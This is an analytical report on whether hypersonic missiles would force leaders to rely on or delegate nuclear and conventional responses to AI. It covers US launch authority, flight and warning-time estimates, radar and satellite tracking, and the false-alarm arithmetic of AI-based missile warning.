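# Reliance on AI and Delegation of Military Responses under Hypersonic Attack

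## From missile warning to response: who decides what

A hypersonic weapon is a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres within the atmosphere. Some strategists argue that an attack with such missiles would leave leaders and commanders so little time that they would have to rely on artificial intelligence, first to judge what was coming and then to respond. The response could range from firing an interceptor at a single missile to launching a nuclear strike on the attacker.

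How much this would change depends on how a warning is passed along today and who along the way has the authority to make decisions. The United States has disclosed more of its procedure than other nuclear powers have, so its system is the usual example, although its war plans and much of the detail remain secret.

### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

Suppose a ballistic missile leaves a silo in Russia and heads for the United States. The infrared sensors of the Space-Based Infrared System, a constellation of US satellites, detect the heat from its engines almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of US launch authority, ground stations then process the data and, before any person has decided anything, send it to three places: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning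 organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

The warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM make the first human judgment when they report to their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They want confirmation from a second source before reporting high confidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command, control and communications explains this principle, "dual phenomenology", as the use of two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A glitch or trick that produces a false heat signature is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. Five large radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide the confirmation,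 and their tracks are also used to estimate where the missile came from and where it will land.

The ground radars cannot detect the missile until it has climbed into their view, but the rest of the process need not wait for them. In *On the Precipice*, a paper on AI and the modernisation of the US nuclear command system, Hays (2026) thinks the satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the radars had provided any data.

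A conference call connects the warning teams to the president. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described a bottom-up process to Knight-Boyle: advisers try to establish what is happening, then more senior people join, and the president joins last, if at all. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command centre would probably bring the president in immediately. These officers cannot order a nuclear launch, but they have a large say in whether the president hears of the warning, how soon, and with what degree of confidence.

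Once on the line, the president gets advice from the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the STRATCOM commander, if they can be reached. Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command". Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

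If participants begin discussing nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". A military aide, who always stays near the president, opens the briefcase known as the "football". It holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options, which a former aide to President Clinton likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of these options, ask STRATCOM to draw up another if time permits, or wait to see what lands. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but, contrary to popular belief, does not unlock any weapons.

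The Pentagon command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message's authentication codes with codes from their own safes. In a squadron of fifty land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each can "vote" to launch by turning their keys. Two crews' votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

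Members of the US military must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Knight-Boyle argues that only the senior officers at the command centre, and probably the STRATCOM commander, would know enough to tell whether a launch order was lawful, since an underground launch crew has no idea why the order came. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. People in the chain have much less freedom to choose once the president has given the order. Most of the human judgment comes earlier, in deciding what the sensors have detected and how to respond.

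### Authority and the machinery that serves it

US military doctrine distinguishes the authority to decide from the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains the two terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that carry information up to the president and orders down to the forces. By some estimates, NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In ordinary usage, "nuclear command and control" refers to both NC2 and NC3, which causes problems only when someone proposes adding AI.

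Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later at the White House, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) is "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout early warning and detection, but wants the president to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that selects and orders a strike would take over some of that authority, unlike software that only cleans up a radar track. Shanahan worries about a case in between, where AI in NC3, or in an ordinary intelligence system that feeds it, shapes what the president believes even though nobody decided to give it a role in the decision.

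### How the missiles fly

Flight path, rather than speed alone, distinguishes hypersonic weapons. The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile comes down far faster than five times the speed of sound, and such missiles have existed since the 1950s.

A ballistic missile burns its rocket engines for the first few minutes and then coasts, spending most of a long flight above the atmosphere. After the engines cut out, its path depends almost entirely on gravity, so warning crews can estimate from the early part of the flight where the warhead will land.

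A hypersonic glider is launched on a similar rocket, so the infrared satellites should detect the launch in the same way. The glider then separates from the rocket and flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere, using lift to stay up and to turn. Knight-Boyle concludes that warning teams would probably be unable to predict its target.

A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that runs during flight, typically a scramjet, which burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. The missile stays in the atmosphere throughout its flight and can launch from an aircraft, a ship or a ground vehicle. According to the Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025), a traditional cruise missile takes up to an hour to reach a ship several hundred miles away, while a hypersonic one takes ten minutes or less.

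Many of these missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and no early-warning sensor can identify which is on board. The officers on the conference call may therefore have very good evidence of a launch but no evidence of whether the warhead is nuclear, which is the most important fact about it.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The option exists because missiles in silos sit at fixed, known locations, so an attacker can aim at them and a president who waits may lose them. During the Cold War, US planners also thought the Soviet Union would be less tempted to try a massive surprise attack if it believed the president could respond before the attack arrived.

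The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can still retaliate after an attack. For the United States, these are chiefly submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, and to some extent bombers, which can leave their bases early and, unlike missiles, turn back.

Sources define the launch options inconsistently. Hays uses "launch on tactical warning" for retaliation after unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, and "launch under attack" for retaliation after the first detonations. The Congressional Research Service uses "launch under attack" for launching missiles before most of the incoming warheads explode, which is close to what others mean by "launch on warning". The US government does not publish which of these options its plans favour. According to Hays, the ambiguity is deliberate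 and the plans contain elements of all of them.

So the president may launch on warning, but no rule requires it. Critics reply that the president would still be under real pressure to do so. Former defense secretary William Perry and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, wrote that US policy is built to drive the president toward launching under attack. Other analysts see nothing inherently dangerous in the option, because the president can always wait and because they doubt that a president and advisers would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The two sides disagree mostly about how a person would behave in those few minutes, and AI is relevant to the same question.

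### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that processes data and gives a person assessments ("these are probably four gliders"), recommendations ("use this option"), or both, which the person may accept or reject. In a warning centre, it might merge satellite and radar tracks into one picture, estimate the probability that an attack is under way, predict the likely targets, or rank the available responses.

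Software counts as decision support because a person can reject its output. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* describes how this ability can weaken gradually. In the simplest case, the software aggregates data, detects patterns and makes recommendations, and the operator clearly still decides. With more autonomy, the software also filters the information and structures the choices before a human sees them. The operator keeps the formal authority but has moved from deciding towards supervising.

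Conventional software already does much of the work of combining sensor data. The role of AI in the nuclear chain is less clear. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, had told the Senate that March that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Shanahan meant uses closer to the launch decision than Cotton did, but neither describes a machine with authority to launch.

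### Three responses

A state under missile attack can respond with force in three broad ways, which differ in who may order them and what sets the deadline.

Interception means destroying the incoming missile in flight, so the interceptor must reach it before it hits its target. Israel's Arrow-3, for example, has repeatedly intercepted Houthi missiles in space. Military commanders far below the head of government usually make the decision, under rules their superiors set in advance. Some defensive systems can also fire automatically once a crew has switched them to that mode. Most interceptions stay tactical, but if the other side might mistake one for an attack, it can become a strategic response, meaning one that can change the course or level of a war between major powers.

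A conventional strike back uses non-nuclear weapons against the attacker's launchers, airfields or command posts. It does not have to be launched before the incoming missiles land, although a commander may want to hit the launchers before they move or fire again. Such a strike on a nuclear power's territory is a grave political decision. The Pentagon's definition of "strategic attack", quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on STRATCOM, includes a "significant, high-consequence" non-nuclear attack with "strategic-level effect". A rival government could reasonably define it the same way, and its warning officers would have the same trouble telling which warheads the incoming missiles carried.

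In the United States, the president alone decides whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The deadline for that decision depends on the choice described above. Under launch on warning, the order must go out before the attacker's warheads arrive. If the country rides out the attack first, the order can come later, as long as someone with authority survives to give it and the surviving forces can receive it.

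### The argument from speed to delegation

Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) argues that hypersonic weapons, along with stealthy cruise missiles and military AI, may make the existing US system too slow for the president to make a considered decision on nuclear retaliation. It proposes an AI-enabled command system as part of the remedy. Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they asked whether the president could decide on retaliation in time and answered that "we do not know". *Hypersonic Aircraft*, published by DIACC, a Dubai publisher on air power, applies similar reasoning to defence. It describes pressure to hand detection, tracking and even the decision to shoot to fast algorithms.

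Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give people more time to confer. Other papers focus on how AI affects the people who use it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks over-reliance on automated systems among the chief dangers of military AI. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a hypothetical officer whose approval of a strike means nothing because she had no time to do anything but approve it.

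Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A hypersonic attack leaves too little time for people to judge the warning and choose a response.
2. An AI system can judge the attack well enough in the time there is.
3. People under such pressure will rely on the system, which is to say that they will act on its output without checking it independently.
4. If a response has to beat the clock, people must delegate it, giving a machine the authority to act without fresh approval for each act.
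5. Human control over the response then fails, and accountability fails with it, because no person can fairly answer for what the machine did.

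## How much time a hypersonic attack leaves

People who argue that hypersonic weapons leave too little time often cite two warning times. In *Speed Over Certainty*, an article for the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, Carrey writes that a Cold War intercontinental missile gave about half an hour of warning and that hypersonic weapons could soon reduce this to less than ten minutes.

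To test this, it helps to separate three lengths of time. Flight time runs from launch to impact and depends on distance, speed and path. Warning time runs from the first detection to impact, so it also depends on the defender's sensors. Decision time is the part of warning time left for people to judge and choose:

decision time = warning time − time for assessment, communication and execution

A new weapon can shorten the warning time while lengthening the flight. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service primer on gliders cites reports that China has tested a rocket that carried a glider into orbit before the glider came down towards its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole and avoid the warning systems that cover the northern route. The southern route from China is longer, at nearly 30,000 km, and would take about an hour at orbital speed. *Technology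 Acquisition and Arms Control*, a study of the US debate on hypersonic weapons, traces the idea to a Soviet system of the 1960s.

### From another continent

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, compared the simulated flight times of a glider and a ballistic warhead launched on the same type of rocket. They modelled the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental US vehicle. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated from test-flight data that the HTV-2 produced 2.6 times as much lift as drag. Its drag was therefore more than a third of its lift, which is high for a vehicle with no engine.

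In the simulation, the glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s. A glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed to drag over 6,000 km. If the target is 8,100 km from the launch site, the remaining 5,000 km takes 16 or 17 minutes at an average of about 5 km/s. The glider therefore reaches the target roughly 27 minutes after launch.

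A ballistic warhead on the most energy-efficient path to the same target climbs above 1,000 km and, by standard orbital mechanics, takes about 30 minutes. It flies faster than the glider but follows a longer path. The attacker could also send it on a flatter path, known as a depressed trajectory, so that it would arrive before the glider. The Congressional Research Service agrees that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead.

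Russia's Avangard glider may well lose less speed than the HTV-2, but even with no drag, the simulated glider would take about 24 minutes. To cover 8,100 km in ten minutes, a missile would have to average 13.5 km/s, more than the 11.2 km/s needed to escape the Earth's gravity. A warning of less than ten minutes must therefore result from a closer launch or later detection.

Even so, three minutes could matter. Analysts estimate that a US president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which implies that the other steps take about twenty of the thirty minutes. If those steps still take that long, a weapon that arrives three minutes sooner cuts the president's decision time by about a third. An attacker could cut it further with a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, assuming the missile could fly one reliably.

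### From the sea

Submarines have posed a much more serious version of this problem since the 1960s, and their missiles could leave less than ten minutes of warning long before anyone deployed a hypersonic glider. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 km away takes about 12 minutes on its most efficient path, but one with speed to spare can fly a flatter path and arrive sooner. At 6 km/s it covers 2,000 km in under six minutes, so it lands about eight minutes after launch even if its engines burn for two or three minutes first.

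The other steps take twenty minutes, too long for a flight of eight or twelve minutes. Officers would have to involve the president almost immediately and shorten everything else, or the president would have to accept that some warheads would land before any response. Whether the president needs to respond before impact is a separate question.

### Radar and the curve of the Earth

Gliders make a larger difference to radar confirmation, because the Earth's curve hides low-flying objects from radars on the ground.

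A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Draw a line from the radar along the horizon until it meets the missile. This line forms a right-angled triangle with the lines from the Earth's centre to the radar and to the missile. The distance along the ground at which the missile comes into view is then

d = R · arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km, and h is the missile's altitude.

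A glider flying at 40 km comes over the horizon of a radar at the target when it is about 710 km away. At 3 km/s, it would arrive about four minutes later. A ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km comes into view about 3,360 km away. If it averages 4.5 km/s over the ground, as it would on a half-hour flight of 8,100 km, it would arrive about 12 minutes later. The radar would therefore have roughly two thirds less time to confirm a glider attack than a ballistic one.

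The formula ignores hills, which block radar beams, and the atmosphere, which bends them slightly over the horizon. More importantly, it gives the distance from the radar rather than from the target. A radar in Greenland might detect a glider bound for Washington well before it arrived, but the glider could also fly around that radar, or pass it and disappear below its horizon again.

Air University (2026) goes further and argues that gliders cross from one radar's field of view to the next so quickly that a continuous track seems impossible. This is probably too strong, because a glider that passes straight over a radar at an altitude of 40 km and a speed of 3 km/s stays in view for nearly eight minutes. Gaps between radars seem to be a bigger problem than speed.

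### What satellites can follow

The Congressional Research Service expects the United States to detect a glider's launch as it would any other. Analysts disagree more about what happens after the rocket burns out.

Air heats much of a fast glider's surface to more than 1,000°C, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below 27°C. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a glider would emit and compared it with published estimates of what US satellites can detect. If a glider starts its glide at 6 km/s, the older Defense Support Program satellites should be able to detect it for the first 19 minutes, which is longer than the entire glide in the 8,100 km example. The newer Space-Based Infrared System should be able to detect it for nearly the whole glide at any range.

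The US Government Accountability Office's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) states that current space-based systems cannot easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons that rivals are designing.

Neither account is conclusive. The real sensitivity of the newer satellites is secret, so Tracy and Wright used figures from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a similar notional system. Even if enough light reaches a sensor, software must still pick the weapon out from a bright and changing background to track it reliably. But the public audit contains no measurements to support the officials' view, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029 on a new constellation to fix the problem. Tracy, who was at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Wright argue that the organisations developing hypersonic weapons have had an interest in overstating what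 the weapons can do. The safest reading is that the satellites would detect the launch and probably much of the glide, but how well they would track the weapon is unknown.

The new constellation will orbit much closer to the Earth, which should improve tracking. But each satellite can observe a given area for only about ten minutes, which means many satellites have to pass the track along. Albon (2024) reported in *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* that test satellites followed a hypersonic flight for the first time that year.

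Most of the operational system is not yet in orbit. Its first batch will have 154 satellites, 126 to relay data and 28 to track missiles. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* reported 84 in orbit after a launch on 10 October 2026. All four launches up to then had carried relay satellites (The Vanguard USA, *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites*), so none of the 28 tracking satellites was in orbit.

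The Space Development Agency, which runs the programme, expects to offer an initial capability from 2027. It has ordered another 54 and then 72 tracking satellites, plus 36 for missile defence, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Issues RFI for Tracking Layer Tranche 4 Demos*. But the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had overestimated how ready some of its technology was and had no schedule for the whole system. A Senate committee wants at least 45 of the more precise hypersonic tracking sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic and Ballistic Missiles* reported in June 2026 that only two, both test models, were in orbit.

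### A regional attack

These weapons are probably more likely to be used soon in a regional attack. Russia announced in 2019 that it had activated two missiles carrying the Avangard, and some analysts expect it to deploy only a small number. China has deployed the DF-17, a glider-carrying missile with an estimated range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. The United States has been slower, although Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reported that US military officials had asked to send the Army's Dark Eagle missile to the Middle East for possible use against Iran.

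At an average of 2 to 3 km/s, a glider with the DF-17's range would take 8 to 17 minutes. A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to cover 2,000 km, so the glider again saves little or no flight time. *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, a Congressional Budget Office study of planned non-nuclear US missiles, found that the hypersonic missiles should be able to strike from thousands of kilometres away in roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It also found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads could provide the necessary speed, accuracy and range, and that the hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more.

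A radar at the target gives much less warning of the glider than of a ballistic missile. A ballistic missile flying 2,000 km reaches an altitude of about 450 km, which keeps it in the radar's view for about ten minutes. The glider comes into view four or five minutes before impact. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, also says that late radar detection and an unpredictable path leave less time to intercept. An interceptor needs time to reach the missile, so its crew has only part of those four or five minutes to decide.

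The Atlantic Council assumes that a naval task group can engage incoming missiles from at least 100 nautical miles (185 km) away, and calculates that the group would have one fifth as much time to respond to a hypersonic cruise missile as to a traditional one. A missile would cover that distance in about nine minutes at Mach 1 and in less than two minutes at Mach 5.

This comparison depends on the task group detecting the slow missile early, perhaps from an aircraft. A radar at sea level can detect a cruise missile skimming 10 m above the waves only when it is about 11 km away, or half a minute from impact at Mach 1. A radar on a tall mast could detect it from somewhat farther away. A hypersonic cruise missile has to fly much higher. At 25 km, it comes into view about 560 km away, or nearly six minutes from impact at Mach 5. A ship with only its own radar could therefore have more time against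 the faster missile, although it would be harder to hit.

These estimates compare as follows, assuming a radar at the target:

| Attack | Launch to impact | In view of the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 8,100 km | about 30 min | about 12 min |
| Intercontinental glider, 8,100 km | about 27 min | 3 to 4 min |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile, 2,000 km | about 12 min, or 8 on a flat path | about 10 min, less on a flat path |
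| Regional glider, 1,500 to 2,000 km | 8 to 17 min | 4 to 5 min |
| Hypersonic cruise missile against a ship, several hundred miles | 10 min or less | about 6 min |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2025), the Army advertises Dark Eagle as staying beyond the range of air and missile defences until it strikes, when "it's too late to react". This claim concerns the crews of those defences. The other side's satellites might still detect the launch, and its leaders might still learn of the attack before impact.

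### Which target, and which warhead

The facts that matter most for a decision may come well after an early warning. Because a glider can turn, an officer might know within a minute or two that it is on its way and still not know, ten minutes later, where it is going.

The area a glider could strike shrinks as it slows. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6.1 km/s can fly up to 7,630 km further in a straight line, or turn towards targets far to either side. It turns by rolling, which redirects part of its lift sideways, so it sinks into denser air and loses speed and range. By the time it has slowed to 1.6 km/s and faded below the newer satellites' estimated detection limit, it can fly at most another 400 km forward or 200 km sideways. Its possible targets then lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

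That may be enough to distinguish an attack on missile silos from an attack on the capital, but not enough for the crew of an interceptor battery that protects a single base. Turning to keep the defender uncertain also has a drawback for the attacker, because every turn slows the glider. Wright and Tracy found in a later paper that gliders probably have to stay fast throughout the glide to evade defences.

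Waiting helps less with identifying the warhead. Carrey notes that the defender may not be able to do this until impact. More tracking data cannot resolve the problem, because the nuclear and conventional versions of a missile may fly exactly alike. Officers could look for other evidence, such as the number of missiles, their origin and the state of the crisis, but each check takes time and none is conclusive.

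The ambiguity is more serious for some weapons than for others. Avangard and the ballistic versions of the missile that carries it are all nuclear-armed, so a confirmed launch of that missile leaves little doubt. The Congressional Research Service knows of no US programme to put nuclear warheads on gliders, but Russian or Chinese officers would have to take this on trust. The doubt is greatest for regional missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and these also leave less time to resolve it. Ballistic missiles that can carry either type create the same problem.

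### Where the time really shrinks

An intercontinental glider leaves the United States nearly as much warning as the ballistic missile it might replace, but less time after radar has confirmed the attack and the target is known. A drop in warning from half an hour to under ten minutes poorly describes the effect of gliders on a country with warning satellites, because it compares an intercontinental ballistic missile with a weapon launched from much closer or detected much later.

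The claim is more accurate for a state that relies on ground radar. The United States and Russia have had warning satellites for decades, and Tracy and Wright describe China as developing its own with reported Russian help. A government that has no such satellites, and no ally to share data from them, might get 12 minutes of warning of a long-range ballistic attack but only four minutes of warning of a glider attack. In a regional war, a commander defending a base has similarly little time, even with satellite warning, if the interceptors need a radar track before they can fire.

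The first premise is strongest for interception in a regional war and much weaker for a US president deciding on nuclear retaliation. But leaders could act on it even where it is false. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* warns that technology that reduces decision time may push states towards a "hair trigger", where retaliation needs no approval from higher up. A government that believed it had only ten minutes might adopt this posture even if the missiles would take nearly thirty to arrive.

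## What an AI system can establish about an incoming attack

Whether an AI system can judge an attack well enough in a few minutes depends on what it has to judge. A commander would want to know whether there is a missile, where it is going, what it carries and what the attacker intends. Satellites and radars collect direct evidence about the missile's existence and path, but almost none about its warhead or the attacker's intent. Software has to infer those from other evidence, as a person would.

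### Detecting and tracking the missile

Machine learning builds software from examples. Developers collect thousands of recordings that people have labelled as, for example, "missile launch" or "sunlight on cloud", and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. This works best when there are many examples and new cases resemble the old ones. Missile launches meet both conditions fairly well. Warning satellites have recorded decades of test firings and space launches, along with fires and reflections that turned out to be harmless.

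*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses of AI in missile warning. Software can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it can discard false tracks. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force to estimate whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. Detecting sensor faults may be as valuable as improving missile detection, since technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

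To track a missile, software has to combine measurements from different sensors, a process called sensor fusion. An infrared satellite measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance, so locating the object usually requires a second satellite or a radar. The software assigns each measurement to an object, estimates the object's position and velocity, predicts where it will be next, and corrects the estimate when the next measurement arrives.

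Software can easily predict the path of a ballistic warhead, but for a glider it has to allow for every turn the vehicle could still make. Machine learning might narrow the possibilities if gliders tend to turn in recognisable ways. But US developers probably have few recordings of Russian and Chinese glider flights, and an attacker can choose a path that nobody has flown in a test.

### The warhead and the attacker's purpose

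No state has attacked another with a nuclear-armed missile, so a program that has to recognise such an attack has no real examples to learn from. Developers could invent examples, but the program would then learn their assumptions about what a nuclear attack looks like.

Tracking data cannot show what a missile carries, but other evidence might help, such as satellite images of trucks leaving a warhead store or intercepted orders to the unit that fired. AI could search for this evidence much faster than analysts. The result would still be a probability based on habits the other side can change.

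Intent is even harder to establish. If five missiles are heading for an air base that houses bombers and a warning radar, the attacker may want to destroy the bombers, to disable the radar before a larger attack, or to strike once and stop. The missiles' tracks would look the same in each case. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of political and military context, which AI systems may lack.

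A system that read intelligence reports and diplomatic messages would have some of that context, but its developers would struggle to check its answers. They can compare a tracking program's prediction with where a test missile landed, but they have no comparable collection of nuclear attacks with known motives.

Human officers have never seen a nuclear missile attack either, so they have no obvious advantage. But an officer can at least report that a case resembles nothing she has trained for, while a program returns a score even for unfamiliar data unless its developers have built in a check for it.

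It is therefore plausible that AI can judge an attack well enough for a crew to know where to aim an interceptor, but much less plausible that it can do so well enough for a president to know whether a nuclear war has begun.

### What the Pentagon is trying to buy

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), DIU wants the software to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of threats. DIU says existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping their models of threats current. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the software is still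 a planned prototype.

The software must display its results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A glider flying at 5 km/s covers 25 km in five seconds, which tracking software can allow for. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software should detect and classify threats and identify who is responsible for them, even when the data is degraded. Neither report gives a comparable target for accuracy, though bidders have to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems.

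The output would be "confidence-scored alerts", warnings that each include an estimate of how likely they are to be right. DIU wants these to support analysts who approve each step, people who supervise an automated process, and fully automated processes. It has therefore left open whether a person would see an alert before another machine acted on it.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has a related project to connect the Space Force's command systems, which do not yet share data properly. Operators have to coordinate them by hand, and DIU considers the resulting delay dangerous when adversaries are using AI to act faster. Companies are also forming partnerships to add AI to missile defence. Military Times mentions Northrop Grumman's with the AI firm Camgian and BAE's with Scale AI.

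These projects mostly concern space operations and missile defence. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on it, for example to protect nuclear command systems from hackers, but is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

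This is some reassurance, but missile defence and nuclear warning overlap. They share some satellites, and a program bought for missile defence could affect what the warning teams tell the president. Shanahan's worry about ordinary intelligence systems that feed the nuclear chain applies here too.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Nobody knows exactly how accurate such a system would be or how often real attacks would occur.

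Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one every 274 years. Suppose also that the system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once every 27 years.

Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99.9 of them on average. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

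99.9 / (99.9 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

An officer who knew only that the system was "99.9% accurate" might badly misread the alarm. The 99.9% is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, but the officer needs the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Officers could misread a confidence score in the same way unless its designers made clear which of these chances it represents.

Now suppose that an alarm counts only if a second sensor confirms it. This sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first system. It would confirm about 98.9 of the 99.9 detected attacks but only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms:

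98.9 / (98.9 + 10) ≈ 91%

The second sensor is much less reliable than the first system, yet its confirmation raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 91%. This is the value of the dual phenomenology that US warning teams look for. But if both must detect an attack, the pair would miss about 1.1 attacks in every 100, compared with 0.1 for the first system alone.

Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of what matters:

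| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None (one system) | 9% |
| The system catches every attack | 9% |
| The system raises a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| An independent second sensor must confirm the alarm | 91% |
| The second sensor confirms 1 false alarm in 10, rather than 1 in 100 | 50% |
| The second sensor repeats all the system's errors | 9% |
| The chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, with one system | 91% |

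Better detection hardly helps, because the system already catches nearly every attack. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, so software that discards false tracks could be very useful. But developers would have trouble proving that they had achieved the rate in the example. By a standard statistical rule, they would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000 per day. They could replay old sensor records instead, but none exist for a new satellite or a new type of missile.

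The last row of the table matters most in a crisis. If leaders already think an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual, the same alarm from the same system goes from probably false to probably real. Sensors cannot supply that starting estimate. Somebody has to judge how likely the adversary is to attack today, which again depends on context and intent. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because armed forces move missiles, hold exercises and jam each other's equipment. An officer who raised the estimated chance of an attack but still assumed the peacetime false-alarm rate would then trust the alarm too much.

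### Shared errors and deception

A second sensor that makes the same mistakes as the first adds no evidence that an alarm is real. Even a modest overlap in their mistakes makes confirmation much less reliable. In the example, if the second sensor confirms 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, a confirmed alarm is no more likely to be real than false.

Sensor fusion could introduce a common source of error between otherwise independent sensors. A satellite and a radar seldom fail together, but if one program processes the data from both, a flaw in that program can affect both results. The program might also use a suspicious satellite signal as a reason to read a doubtful radar return as a missile. Officers would then see two confirmations, although the second depended on the first. Engineers can reduce this danger by having separate programs assess each sensor's data before combining the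 results, but programs trained on the same data may still share weaknesses.

Bad intelligence can spread through a fused picture in the same way. Agahi warns against acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The US military used AI to identify potential targets in that war, but this alone does not show that AI selected the school.

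The calculation also assumes that false alarms are accidents. An enemy, or a third party that wanted to start a war, could cause one deliberately and would probably choose a day when an attack already seemed likely. It could try to deceive both sensors at once, or attack the software that combines their data.

Decoys are the most familiar form of deception. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported on DIU's 4 February call for sensors that could track ballistic and hypersonic missiles and distinguish real threats from decoys. DIU planned to demonstrate the sensors in orbit within two years. Decoys are a bigger problem with ballistic warheads than with gliders, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space. In the atmosphere, air slows the balloon much more, so a convincing decoy for a glider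 would have to fly rather like a glider.

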